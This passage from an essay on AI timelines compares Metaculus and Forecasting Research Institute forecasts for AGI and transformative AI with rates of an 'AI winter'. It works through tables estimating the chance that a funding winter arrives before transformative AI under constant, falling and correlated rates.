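The newest large forecasts are for AGI, and they differ widely. On Metaculus in July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. Counting from December 2026, that median corresponds to a constant rate of about 12% a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, published a much later date in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term questions, is 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and both that figure and the 80% by 2100 work out at about 2.2% a year. The institute's definition of AGI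 is demanding, since a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than the panel does, but the milestone it follows most closely is the automation of coding, which would come before TAI. The short case below is therefore an illustration, with an even chance of TAI by the end of 2030. Each cell shows the chance that a winter comes first:

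| TAI forecast | Rate for TAI | Winter rate 0.75% | Winter rate 3% | Winter rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance by the end of 2030 | 17% | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| Metaculus | 12% | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2.2% | 25% | 58% | 82% |

At a winter rate of 3%, a winter is almost three times as likely to come first with the experts' date as with the Metaculus date. Someone who accepts the experts' date should think a winter more likely than not to come first, even if autumn 2026 turns out to have been a passing scare. With the Metaculus date, TAI is more likely to come first, even at a winter rate of 10%.

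These figures are probably slightly too high. The formula should use the rate of TAI while no winter has yet occurred, but forecasters who name a date for AGI may already have allowed for a winter on the way. If so, that rate is higher than the one in the table. Grunewald's model has less of this problem, because spending in it rises smoothly to a maximum.

### How the definition of TAI changes the answer

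In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks and afterwards surveyed the participants about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports their answers for two milestones by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. TAI meant a year in which world output exceeded 115% of its highest level in any earlier year, half the growth that the strictest test requires. The last column uses Grunewald's winter rate of 0.75%, from about the same time:

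| Forecasters | Milestone | Chance by 2070 | Yearly rate | Chance of a winter first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | AGI | 25% | 0.61% | 55% |
| Experts | TAI | 16% | 0.37% | 67% |
| Superforecasters | AGI | 13% | 0.30% | 72% |
| Superforecasters | TAI | 3.8% | 0.08% | 90% |

With the same winter forecast, the chance that a winter comes first ranges from 15% using Grunewald's own TAI date to 90% using the superforecasters' growth test. The dates are old, as the survey began in the month ChatGPT came out, but the gap between the two milestones probably still matters. If using the growth test lowers the current experts' rate of 2.2% in the same proportion as in 2022, the rate becomes 1.3% with the earlier experts' ratio or 0.6% with the superforecasters'. With a winter rate of 3%, the chance of a winter first then rises from 58% to 69% or 83%.

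Forecasts seem to depend partly on a question's wording. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070 but only a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year up to 2100. The second question describes the same event and allows 30 more years, so its probability should be at least as high. The experts' answers were inconsistent in the same way, at 16% and 10%. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate and did not discuss their answers, so small differences between the survey's percentages mean little.

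### Why constant rates mislead

Grunewald's own model gives TAI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2045, so the rate of arrival is not constant. It averages 4.1% a year before 2040 and about 18% a year in the early 2040s. For a given median date, a rate that rises like this makes a winter slightly less likely to come first, because TAI is less likely to arrive very late. If TAI were certain to arrive in 2040, Grunewald's winter rate would give a 12% chance of a winter coming first, instead of the 15% given by a constant TAI rate.

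It may be more realistic now to assume instead that the yearly chance of TAI will fall. If progress depends on multiplying training compute, that chance could be highest in the next few years and drop once companies can no longer afford such growth. Suppose that TAI has a rate of 10% a year until the end of 2030 and 2% afterwards, while the winter rate is always 5%. The chance that a winter comes first is then 54%, because a winter is much more likely than TAI to come first if neither has happened by 2031. Using only today's rates would give 33%.

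The two rates can also change together. A single disappointment, such as an expensive model that barely improves on the last one, could make investors leave and also show that TAI is further away than people thought. For example, if the annual rates were 2% for a winter and 10% for TAI and stayed there, a winter would come first 17% of the time. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year of a serious disappointment, which raises the winter rate to 20% and lowers the TAI rate to 2%. TAI would then come first of the three 45% of the time, and a winter 9% of the time. In the remaining 45% of cases the disappointment would come first, and a winter would then come before TAI in ten cases out of eleven. The total chance of a winter before TAI would be about 50%, three times the chance with constant rates.

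Good news would have the opposite effect, because systems that seem close to TAI attract money. If breakthroughs that raise the TAI rate to 30% and cut the winter rate to 1% are as common as disappointments, the chance of a winter first falls from 50% to 36%. These figures are invented, and they matter less than the direction of the error. An observer in a boom sees a low winter rate and a high TAI rate, and the formula treats both as permanent, so it tends to understate the chance that a winter comes first.

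### When TAI would arrive after a winter

How much a winter would delay TAI depends on how long it lasts and how much it slows progress. Suppose the yearly chance of TAI falls in proportion to progress, from 12% to 3%. That is close to the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives when additions of new chips halve. Each year of winter then brings only as much progress as three months at the earlier pace, so a six-year winter delays the median date by four and a half years. A forecaster who expected TAI in late 2032 would move the date to about the middle of 2037 if the winter began now. A 20-year winter would move it to around 2050.

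The calculation assumes that a winter changes only the speed of progress, but the cause of the winter would also be evidence about how far away TAI had been. If a rise in interest rates or a scandal at a chipmaker started the collapse, forecasters would have little reason to change their view of the technology, and a delay of a few years would be a fair estimate. If the collapse followed several disappointing models, they would also have a reason to doubt their original forecast for TAI. In the example above, a disappointment lowers the TAI rate to 2% a year, which makes the median wait about 35 years even before allowing for any loss of funding.
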